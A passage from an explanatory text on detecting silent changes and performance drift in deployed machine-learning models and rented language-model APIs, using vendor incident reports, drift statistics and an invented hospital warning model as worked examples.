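The 2026 problems followed a similar course. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says Anthropic began investigating in early March, after users complained. The cut in reasoning was deliberate. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company told users about the change. The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal tests, but Anthropic removed it after a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation. InfoQ (2026) lists other reasons why the company missed the problems, including that its staff used different builds of Claude Code from the public and that the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for a while.

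Both companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in presenting what happened as honest mistakes. Customers cannot check, for instance, Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand. The accounts are more convincing where they embarrass the companies, as when both admit that their tests missed problems that became clear from users' experience.

Staying on one model version would not have protected anyone from the six Anthropic problems, because none of them involved a new version. The 2026 problems did not affect the API, so a company that sent its own requests to Claude would not have been affected, while programmers using Claude Code got worse results. Customers therefore need to test the product they actually use.

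### Detecting a silent change from outside

Researchers have developed cheap ways to detect changes in a rented model without the supplier's help. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers send the letter "x" many times, asking for one token in reply each time, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods.

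These averages vary a little even when the supplier has changed nothing, because it processes requests in different batches and on different machines. To allow for this, the researchers pool the readings from both periods, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random groups differ by at least as much as the real periods did. If they rarely do, the supplier has probably changed something.

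Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 very large jumps, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly because such models made up most of the endpoints. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers could not confirm the changes. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

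Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at the prices the researchers used, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned log probabilities. A method from a 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually begins its reply to a given input with the same token every time. For a few inputs, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the first token switches between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and stop the switching. Chauvin and colleagues found such inputs for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. In a separate trial, they watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to a different model.

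Honest suppliers also run the same model in slightly different ways, which could cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit on 26 honest endpoints, and needed a few hundred requests to detect a supplier that used another model for 10% of replies. But a dishonest supplier might recognise test requests and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* raises this risk for tests that use specially constructed inputs.

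None of these methods shows whether the answers have got better or worse. They can also miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly probe would have reached a wrong server about once every five days on average. These methods are useful for deciding when to run a proper test, but they do not replace one.

### Comparing two versions case by case

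The invented hospital first requests a dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one, instead of a name that always points to the newest. It records the version, its own prompt and all the settings. This doesn't guarantee stability, because customers have no practical way to verify that a fixed version stays the same, and the supplier may retire it. In 2023, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. The main benefit of a dated version is that it gives the hospital time to test the replacement. A hospital that wants more control can run an open-weight model on its own computers, if it can afford the equipment and staff.

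Next, the hospital builds a test set of 500 notes that experienced nurses have labelled. It keeps the set private, because a later model may be trained on a published test, which would raise its score without any real improvement. Chen and colleagues used recent programming problems for this reason. The hospital also runs the test through the same software that handles live notes, so that a reply in the wrong format counts as an error.

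The hospital then has to decide how often to repeat the test. Of the seven problems in the suppliers' table, five lasted less than a month and two less than a week, so a monthly test could have missed five and a weekly test could have missed two. A reasonable compromise would be to run a small test every day and the full set each week and before any planned change.

#### What the average hides

Suppose the supplier offers a new version, and both versions answer 90% of the 500 notes correctly. Comparing the answers note by note gives this table:

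| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 430 | 20 | 450 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The 20 notes that only the old version got right are regressions, and they make up 4% of the test. They don't show up in the average score because the new version also corrected 20 of the old version's errors. If all 20 regressions are in notes about patients who speak little of the hospital's language, the hospital has good reason to refuse the update even though the scores are equal.

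*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls such cases negative flips and counts them as a share of the answers the old version got right. By that measure, the rate here is 20 of 450, or 4.4%. In one of the paper's examples, the old version of the open-weight model Qwen correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the updated version chose the howler monkey.

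Chen and colleagues' medical exam results show the same effect. GPT-4's score fell by only 4.2 percentage points between March and June, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Therefore, between 4.2% and 8.2% of all its answers went from right to wrong. The higher figure applies if every changed answer was right in one of the two versions.

More recent models have regressions too, and the rate depends on the customer's prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced regressions of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A customer may therefore learn little about its own product from a supplier's regression figures. Returning to an older model also caused regressions in the study. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost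 6.7% of correct judgements with one of the prompts, and going back lost 21.8% of those the newer model had got right. The hospital should run the same comparison before a rollback.

Predicting which cases the new model will get wrong would help, because those cases could be sent to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with several signals, such as how confident the new model was and how much its probabilities differed from the old model's. No signal worked best for every task or update. Their method also needs access to a model's internal workings, which suppliers of closed models do not give. They tested it only on fairly small open-weight models.

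#### The paired test

Suppose instead that 30 answers turned wrong and only 10 turned right. The new version then scores 430 of 500, or 86%. To check whether chance could explain the drop from 90%, the hospital can use a paired test called McNemar's test. It ignores the notes that both versions got right or both got wrong, because they don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the remaining 40 notes would be equally likely to be one that only the old version got right or one that only the new version got right, like a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

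If the hospital had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 500 notes, the corresponding probability would have been about 5%, and the hospital might have dismissed the drop. The paired test is more sensitive here because both versions were tested on the same easy and difficult notes.

With 20 regressions and 20 corrections, the paired test shows no difference because the two versions are equally accurate overall. The test doesn't measure whether the regressions are acceptable, so a nurse still needs to read all 20.

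Some apparent regressions may be random. Chen and colleagues ran the same opinion survey twice on each of two versions of GPT-3.5, and 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The hospital should run the old version twice to see how often its answers change, and rerun each apparent regression several times on both versions. If the old version was nearly always right about a note, nine wrong answers in ten runs of the new version deserve more concern than five.

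### When a task takes many steps

Small error rates matter more for AI agents because they work through a series of actions, and one failed step can ruin the whole task. If a task has 50 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing the task. If an update lowers the success rate of each step to 98%, that chance falls to 36%. A test of 500 single steps would probably not detect the one-point drop, so an organisation should also test whole tasks.

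The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. It may also misunderstand the task at the start and get every later step wrong.

The success rate an organisation needs also limits the length of the tasks it can give an agent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. It estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The 99% example shows why the second length is shorter. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes about 50% of 69-step tasks, 80% of 22-step tasks and 95% of five-step tasks. The 50% figure is therefore of little use to an organisation that cannot tolerate failure in half of its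 tasks.

#### Measuring reliability apart from capability

An agent's average success rate does not show how consistently it behaves. Suppose one agent always completes the same 10 of 20 tasks and always fails the other 10, while another has an even chance of completing each of the 20. Both succeed half the time, but an organisation can use the first agent safely by giving it only the 10 tasks it can do.

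*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* includes a measure that separates these two agents. The researchers run each task several times, calculate the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The agent with fixed results scores 1, because p is always 0 or 1, and the agent with even chances scores 0. Other measures in the study compare success rates before and after a small disturbance, such as a rephrased request, a tool that times out or a database that returns its fields in a different order.

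The study applied 12 such measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose clearly but overall reliability improved only slightly, and the leading developers' models had similar results. The researchers say consistency and the ability to recognise likely failure need the most work. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and another weighting could give a different trend. The researchers left safety out of the score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. The study appeared in February 2026, so newer agents may do better.

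Comparing the actions an agent takes from one run to the next can help to reveal a change in a supplier's product. During the Claude Code problems of 2026, a user named Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files, containing 234,760 actions. InfoQ reports that she found Claude had shifted from investigating the code first to editing it first. Anthropic's account did not confirm every claim in her analysis, but the symptoms she described closely matched the faults it found. An organisation that logs its agent's actions can make the same comparison without labels.

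## Watching inputs and outputs before the correct answers are known

The invented hospital waits days to learn which patients deteriorated, but it has every patient's inputs and score immediately. Staff can compare these with the statistics they saved at the acceptance test. This comparison can reveal a broken data feed within hours, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model now makes more errors.

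### What the hospital can watch from the first day

| Signal | What staff check | A change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Missing values, units and impossible readings | The laboratory renames the code for a blood test |
| Inputs | Patients' ages and blood results | The hospital takes over a clinic with different patients |
| Outputs | The share of patients flagged and the spread of predicted risks | The surgical wards start to use the model |
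| Confidence | The share of patients whose risk is close to the cutoff | More patients have unclear or conflicting results |
| Overrides | The share of alarms that nurses dismiss | Deterioration becomes rarer |

The simplest checks are on data quality. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, lists wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the faults that cause prediction errors. When the laboratory renamed its test code, the share of missing results on the affected ward would have jumped to 100% in a day. A daily count of missing results for each ward would have caught this long before anyone could measure the fall in sensitivity.

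Changes in the outputs can be harder to spot. When the model's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the number of alarms fell from 1,350 to 1,300 a month. The monthly number has a standard deviation of about 34 from chance alone. It would vary from its average by 50 or more about one month in seven, so staff looking at a single month would have had no reason to worry.

For a model that chooses between answers, Guan and colleagues suggest tracking both confidence and entropy. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, and entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers. Higher entropy means more uncertainty, but a model can also give a high probability to a wrong answer.

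Overrides come from people who have seen the patient. Suppose nurses dismiss every false alarm and no true ones. If deterioration falls from 5% to 2% of admissions, the share of alarms they dismiss rises from 70% to 86%. If deterioration stays at 5% but the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the share rises only to 73%, because the additional missed cases produce no alarms to dismiss. Nurses may also dismiss more alarms because they are busy, so the hospital should ask them about any rise before blaming the model.

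Naveed and colleagues found that methods for monitoring performance and drift are more mature than those for monitoring the responsible use of AI, including fairness. The hospital can partly make up for this by running each check separately for patients who speak little of its language.

### Three ways to compare old and new data

#### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The user divides a variable into bands and applies this formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

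PSI = the sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the ages of the hospital's patients have changed since the acceptance test:

| Age | Old share | New share | Change | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.0405 |
| 50 to 74 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 or over | 30% | 40% | +0.10 | 0.288 | 0.0288 |
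| All | 100% | 100% | | | 0.0693 |

The index is about 0.07. By convention, teams take no action below 0.1, investigate from 0.1 to 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25. The hospital would therefore do nothing, even though it now admits 1,000 more patients aged 75 or over each month.

These levels have a weak basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave them in an example without stating a statistical hypothesis. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use them without regard to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

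The levels are also the same for every sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers in ten equal bands, all drawn from an unchanged population, and the index reached 0.25 in 24% of them. With 500 borrowers it almost never did. The researchers also object that with 500 borrowers the index almost never reached 0.25 after a moderate shift. This criticism is less serious than the false alarms in small samples, because the shift they chose had a true value of 0.1, which calls only for investigation under Lewis's scheme.

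The index is better used together with the sample size. If nothing has changed, the number of patients multiplied by the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard distribution for testing counts. With three bands, chance produces a product above 6 only 5% of the time. For 10,000 admissions the product is 693, so the change in ages is certainly real. With the same index and only 50 admissions, it would be 3.5, and chance would produce at least that much about 18% of the time.

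This calculation shows whether a change is real but not whether it is large enough to matter. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, propose a measure of size that doesn't depend on the number of cases, and suggest treating values above 0.1 as substantial. The change in ages scores 0.13, which is substantial by their threshold but falls in the lowest category of Lewis's levels. They base their threshold on a few simulated examples. They also warn that the PSI becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two samples.

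Using the customary levels can also leave an alarm permanently on, which makes it of little use for spotting new problems. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), the PSI of a loan model's scores was 1.03, about four times the customary level for rebuilding a model, in a period to which the researchers had added no artificial change.

#### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

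The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares ages without grouping them into bands. For every age, staff calculate the share of acceptance-test patients at or below that age and the same share for the current month's patients, then find the largest gap between the two shares. In the example, 30% of the acceptance-test patients and 20% of the current month's patients are under 50, so the largest gap is at least ten percentage points. With 4,000 patients in the first group and 10,000 in the second, chance would produce a largest gap above about 2.5 points only 5% of the time.

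In large samples, the test detects changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 bank customers, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size in which 50.5% are men. The test rejects the hypothesis of no change because chance alone would produce a gap this large only 0.15% of the time.

The test also requires values with a natural order, so it is unsuitable for comparing how many patients come from each ward. It examines one input at a time, so it would miss a change in how ages and creatinine readings are paired if the ages and readings themselves stayed the same.

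#### A classifier that tells old data from new

Training a classifier to tell old patients from new ones can reveal such combinations. The hospital takes 2,000 old records and 2,000 new ones, trains the classifier on half of each group and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 53% on the 2,000 test records would suggest a change, because guessing would do at least that well only about 0.4% of the time.

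The hospital first has to remove fields such as the admission date, which would reveal which records are new. Staff can then read the records that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. If nearly all of them come from one ward, staff can start looking for the cause there.

### How well these tests detect a change

The best-known comparison of these methods, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), is now dated. It used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. The researchers added noise, rotated images, removed part of one class and altered some images to fool a classifier. They varied how strong each change was and how many images it affected, and gave each method between 10 and 10,000 new images.

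An image contains many pixels, so most of the methods first condensed it into a few numbers. The best method overall used the probabilities that an image classifier gave for its ten possible answers. It ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each probability and corrected for the number of tests. The table shows how often this method detected a change, and the same for a classifier that distinguished old images from new ones.

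| New images | Tests on the image classifier's outputs | Classifier telling old from new |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

With 10,000 images, the first method detected all the large changes but only 54% of the small ones. This is encouraging for the invented hospital, because it already has its model's scores and could test them with very little extra work. However, the hospital's model gives one probability per patient instead of ten, and it uses tables of measurements, which may change differently from images.

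Some of the changes the methods detected were harmless. In one experiment, the new images showed objects from different angles. The methods correctly detected the change, but the image classifier was as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues even found a difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

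To find out whether a change was harmful, the researchers checked the model's accuracy on the images that looked most clearly new, which required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. In a hospital, a doctor could similarly review a few dozen unusual records, though the model may do worse on these than on the new patients as a whole.

### Alarms about changes that do no harm

If the hospital ran 50 independent tests a day at the 5% level and nothing had changed, it would get an average of 2.5 false alarms a day, or about 900 a year. It would get at least one on 92% of days, and staff would soon stop investigating the alarms.

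The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 tests uses a level of 0.1%. False alarms then occur on at most about one day in 20. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. With one day's admissions (about 333 patients), a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on age would need a gap of about 11 points instead of 8, so it might miss the ten-point change in the example. If the hospital tested a week's admissions together, a gap of 5 points would be enough.

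Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which is less strict than trying to prevent every false alarm. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan (2025) adapts statistical process control, which factories use to separate faults from normal variation. Tan reports that the adapted method detects more real changes than earlier methods when computing power is limited.

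However, correcting for many tests does not prevent alarms about changes that are real but harmless. With 10,000 admissions a month, almost any change in the patients will eventually trigger even a strict test. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any band's share has moved by more than a tolerable amount, rather than whether anything has changed. With a tolerance of, say, five percentage points, the hospital's rise in patients aged 75 or over would raise an alarm, but the bank's half-point change would not.

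#### Giving more weight to inputs that matter

A tolerance for each input still treats height and lactate alike, even if the model barely uses height. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) weights the change in each input by its importance to a model, and tests this method on a year of encrypted internet traffic. The hospital could do the same and investigate a small change in lactate before a larger one in height. But importance scores come from the old data. A field that mattered little when its values were normal might have a large effect once it contains values the model wasn't trained on, so this ranking shouldn't replace the data quality checks.

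#### Using knowledge of the surrounding system

Sometimes only information from outside the model can explain a change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger customers suddenly drop, and three possible causes would produce the same statistics. If the shop has advertised to older customers, it can wait. If a competitor's sale has attracted the younger ones, the shop needs to retrain the model. If someone has changed the format of the data, the shop has to repair the feed.

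In the invented hospital, a dated list of new equipment, ward closures and changes in treatment would help staff choose between explanations. Leest and colleagues found that organisations widely use such knowledge but often keep it in chat messages and personal notes. A shared list probably takes fewer resources than any other remedy here. It can also mislead staff, who may blame every alarm on a clinic that opened last week and overlook a faulty sensor.

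#### Testing only for harmful changes

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that aims to raise an alarm only when a model is likely to be making more errors. D3M generates many slightly different versions of a neural network's last layer, all plausible given the training data. For each batch of inputs, it measures how often each version disagrees with the main prediction and records the highest rate. If this rate is higher than in nearly all of the old batches, D3M raises an alarm. The idea is that a shift in the data is more likely to cause errors if it makes the versions disagree.

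The researchers tested D3M on tissue slides from different hospitals, heart disease records and photographs, and on a model that predicts death within 14 days. They report that it raised few alarms after harmless changes and was competitive with other methods at detecting harmful ones.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer method, CALD, with 15 others on 14 datasets. CALD monitors tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table when given some labelled examples. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its original predictions on a new batch of cases while staying correct on a set of old labelled ones. If the new cases resemble the old ones, this retraining makes the model less accurate on the old cases. If the new cases are very different, the model's predictions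 on them can change without that loss of accuracy, so CALD raises an alarm when the error on the old cases is unusually low.

According to the researchers, CALD matched or beat the other methods at detecting harmful changes and was much less likely to raise alarms about harmless ones. They admit that its mathematical guarantee of detection applies only to extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets they checked met the guarantee's conditions. For the main results, they chose one of CALD's settings using data they knew had shifted, which a hospital would not have, although they separately tested a fixed setting.

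Each study evaluates a method that its own authors designed, and the same researcher led both, so independent tests would be valuable. The methods also work only with certain kinds of model, so a hospital using an ordinary logistic regression would have to build a different model before it could use either.

Dolin and colleagues instead recommend testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated margin. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise tests for an excessive loss of performance. Testing for such a loss addresses the hospital's main concern, but measuring performance properly requires labels.

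### Estimating accuracy without labels

A calibrated model's average confidence estimates its accuracy. If a calibrated model classifies five cases with confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.70, it should get 3.95 of them right on average, so its expected accuracy is 79%.

Staff at the invented hospital can estimate sensitivity in a similar way before any labels arrive. At release, the predicted risks add up to about 400 for the 1,350 flagged patients and about 100 for the other 8,650. Staff can therefore expect about 500 patients to deteriorate, about 400 of them flagged, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 80%.

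The estimate fails if the meaning of the scores changes. After the hospital started to count emergency oxygen as deterioration (a concept shift), true sensitivity was 72%, but the estimate would have stayed at 80% because the scores had not changed.

A model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy on unfamiliar data, even when the definition of a correct answer hasn't changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that estimates accuracy from confidence without averaging it. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 old cases. The method finds the confidence level that 900 of those cases exceed. If only 840 of 1,000 new cases exceed the same level, it estimates an accuracy of 84%. Across a range of image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier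 methods.

When a model predicts a number, a second model can estimate the size of the first one's errors. In the master's thesis *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, Víquez Segura (2023) tried this on forecasts of avocado sales and taxi demand and concluded that such estimates are useful early warnings. But the second model learns from past errors, so its estimates may be wrong when the first model starts to fail in a new way.

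#### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that old labelled data and new unlabelled data are not enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data. Determining it also requires assumptions about how the data has shifted, and these must be strong enough to determine P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the inputs, for the new cases.

A simpler invented model shows why. It flags every patient with high lactate and uses no other input. Of 1,000 patients, 320 have high lactate, and half of these deteriorate. A month later, 500 of 1,000 have high lactate. This could be a prevalence shift, in which an epidemic has made deterioration more common. It could also be an input shift, in which more patients have high lactate but a patient with a given lactate result is as likely to deteriorate as before.

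| Per 1,000 patients | Before | After a prevalence shift | After an input shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate, so flagged | 320 | 500 | 500 |
| False alarms | 160 | 100 | 250 |
| Missed patients | 40 | 100 | 29 |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% | 28% |

The inputs and alarms are identical after both shifts, but the error rates differ, so no analysis of the unlabelled records can show which rate is correct. Knowledge of the surrounding system can help here too. If doctors know an epidemic has begun, they have a reason to prefer the first explanation.

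The same limit applies to tests for harmful change, such as D3M and CALD. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* reports an experiment that changed only the labels of its loan data. Every label-free measure stayed exactly the same. This was inevitable, since none of the measures used the labels, but it shows that they can miss such a change completely.

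Such a change may be deliberate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who adopt new methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones. A bank that monitored only inputs could lose money for months before it learned of the change from customers' complaints.

### Monitoring text

Some faults in text are easy to count. For example, the hospital's software can count how often the rented language model that reads nurses' notes replies with anything other than "yes" or "no". If an update made the model answer in full sentences, the count would jump on the first day. For longer texts, such as summaries of a patient's stay, staff could track each text's length and the share of its drug names that also appear in the patient's notes.

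Comparing the meanings of texts takes more work. Software can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The hospital can then train a classifier to tell old embeddings from new ones, as it did with patient records.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) presents a monitor that does not require users to decide in advance what kind of change to look for. The monitor makes imaginary bets on how new texts will differ from old ones, and revises its guess as texts arrive. If nothing has changed, it should not make money on average, so a large gain is evidence of a change. One version bets on embeddings, and another uses concepts proposed by a language model, which staff can understand.

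On three real datasets, including one from an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes, these monitors detected changes sooner than monitors that used a fixed measure and had the same false-alarm level. They control false alarms only approximately, but the control improves when more old texts are available for calibration. A detected change may also be harmless; for example, the summaries might differ because patients have different illnesses in winter.

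#### Scoring by another model

To measure quality, the hospital could have a second language model, often called a judge, score each summary from 1 to 5. This is faster than asking nurses, but the judge may change too. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The newer version of Gemini that judged search results got some cases wrong that the older version had got right.

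Suppose the average score falls from 4.2 to 3.9. The summaries may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. To tell these apart, the hospital can save 200 old summaries with the notes behind them and have the judge rescore them each week. If their average also falls by 0.3, the judge has probably changed. If it stays the same, staff should look at the new summaries and check whether the patients have changed.

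This check can miss a judge that has become more lenient only about a kind of error that is rare in the 200 saved summaries. If one supplier provides both models, an update could also make the summaries worse and the judge less critical of them, leaving the average score unchanged. The hospital therefore still needs nurses to score a sample of current summaries and compare their scores with the judge's.

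## Measuring errors once correct answers arrive

After the hospital began to count emergency oxygen as deterioration, the invented model's sensitivity fell, but staff could not detect this from its scores. Once staff know which patients deteriorated, they can count the misses and see such a fall, whatever kind of shift caused it. Naveed and colleagues note that checks against labels measure a drop in performance directly. But labels are slow and expensive to collect, and for some cases nobody can collect them.

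### Why labels are hard to get

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the decline of a mental-health classifier, with an alarm set to go off when the positive predictive value fell more than 5% below its baseline. When labels arrived instantly, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. When they arrived months or years late, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off during the simulation. Tests on the three most important inputs detected nothing either.

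Error rates calculated from the first labels to arrive can be misleading, because those cases are unusual. A patient who deteriorates on the first night has a label the next morning, and a model that scores patients on admission probably catches such patients more easily than those who deteriorate a week later. If the hospital calculated sensitivity for this week's admissions today, the result would probably be too high. It should choose a fixed waiting period, say 14 days, and calculate sensitivity only for patients admitted at least that long ago.

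Some labels never arrive because the organisation acted on the prediction. For example, a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call these selective labels. A lender that would normally reject 300 applicants could approve a random 15 of them and count each as 20 when measuring errors, if it can afford the extra defaults.

The hospital's alarms also change outcomes, since a flagged patient may never deteriorate if doctors treat them early. A doctor who labels the record has to judge whether that patient would have deteriorated without treatment. The figures below assume that doctors judge this correctly.

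Dolin and colleagues mention substitutes that are easier to obtain than the correct answers, including billing codes, laboratory results and earlier outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that these substitutes can be noisy and get worse over time.

### How many records to review

Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to read a record and decide on the label. Labelling all 10,000 admissions in a month would take about 1,670 hours, so the hospital reviews a sample. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of true cases it needs is

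n = [1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 109

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% and the 80%. Only one admission in 20 is a true case, so the hospital has to review about 2,180 randomly chosen admissions, which takes about 363 hours. Smaller falls need far more work. To detect a fall from 80% to 75%, the hospital would need about 418 true cases, or 8,360 admissions.

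Reviewing only flagged patients cannot measure sensitivity, though it would be easier because nurses visit them anyway and about 30% are true cases. If 400 of 1,350 alarms are true, the model may have missed 100 other true cases or 400. Its sensitivity would then be 80% or 50%, and the flagged patients would look the same either way.

The hospital can save work by reviewing more of the patients who are likely to be informative and then correcting for this with weights. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients the model misses each month score just below the cutoff. The hospital reviews 1,200 records and finds these true cases:

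| Group | Patients | Reviewed | True cases found | Each counts as | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 230 | 68 | 5.87 | 399 |
| Just below the cutoff | 2,000 | 600 | 27 | 3.33 | 90 |
| All other patients | 6,650 | 370 | 1 | 17.97 | 18 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,200 | 96 | | 507 |

Estimated sensitivity is 399 of 507, or 79%. This plan is about as precise as a random sample of 2,180 and needs 45% fewer reviews. Without the weights, the estimate would be 68 of 96, or 71%, and sensitivity would appear to have declined when it had not.

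The saving depends on the model's errors staying near the cutoff. Each true case found among the low-scoring patients counts as 18, so finding two instead of one would lower the estimate to 76%. When the renamed blood test made the software fill in averages, some very sick patients may have received low scores. A fault like that would make the estimate much less certain.

Labelling mistakes can also make a model's performance appear to decline. If the doctors find every true case but wrongly record 1% of the 9,500 patients who stayed well as having deteriorated, they create 95 false cases, and the model will have flagged only about 10 of them. Measured sensitivity then drops from 80% to about 69%. A second doctor should therefore check every case the first one records, and neither doctor should see the model's score.

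### False alarms from repeated tests

A 5% chance of a false alarm is acceptable for one test, but if the hospital repeats the test every month on new patients, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and an 84% chance in three years, even if the model never gets worse. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that with daily checks at the 5% level, a false alarm within a year is almost certain.

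The problem also occurs in practice with AI judges. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeatedly applied a standard test to such judges' latest scores. On two datasets, the test raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

A manager who judges a model from a monthly chart, without a formal test, may react to variation that has little to do with the model. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) followed models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. Xu kept the relation between scores and repayment fixed and drew new outcomes for the same loans. This reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in one model's AUC, with a 95% interval from 57% to 100%. Most of that variation could therefore have occurred without any change in the relation between scores and repayment.

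The hospital could apply the Bonferroni correction to the 36 monthly tests in three years. Each test would then need about 250 true cases instead of 109 to have the same chance of detecting the fall. Each test would also use only that month's data, so three slightly disappointing results in a row would count for no more than one.

### Keeping a running total of misses

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence case by case. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted them to deaths after heart surgery. After each true case, the user adds a weight to a running total:

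new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + weight)

The invented hospital wants to know when the miss rate has risen from 20% to 30%. To weight each case, it divides the probability of the result at the 30% rate by its probability at the 20% rate, then takes the natural logarithm. A miss adds ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.405, and a catch adds ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.134.

| True case | Result | Weight | Running total |
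|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | −0.134 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Missed | +0.405 | 0.810 |
| 4 | Caught | −0.134 | 0.676 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.405 | 1.081 |

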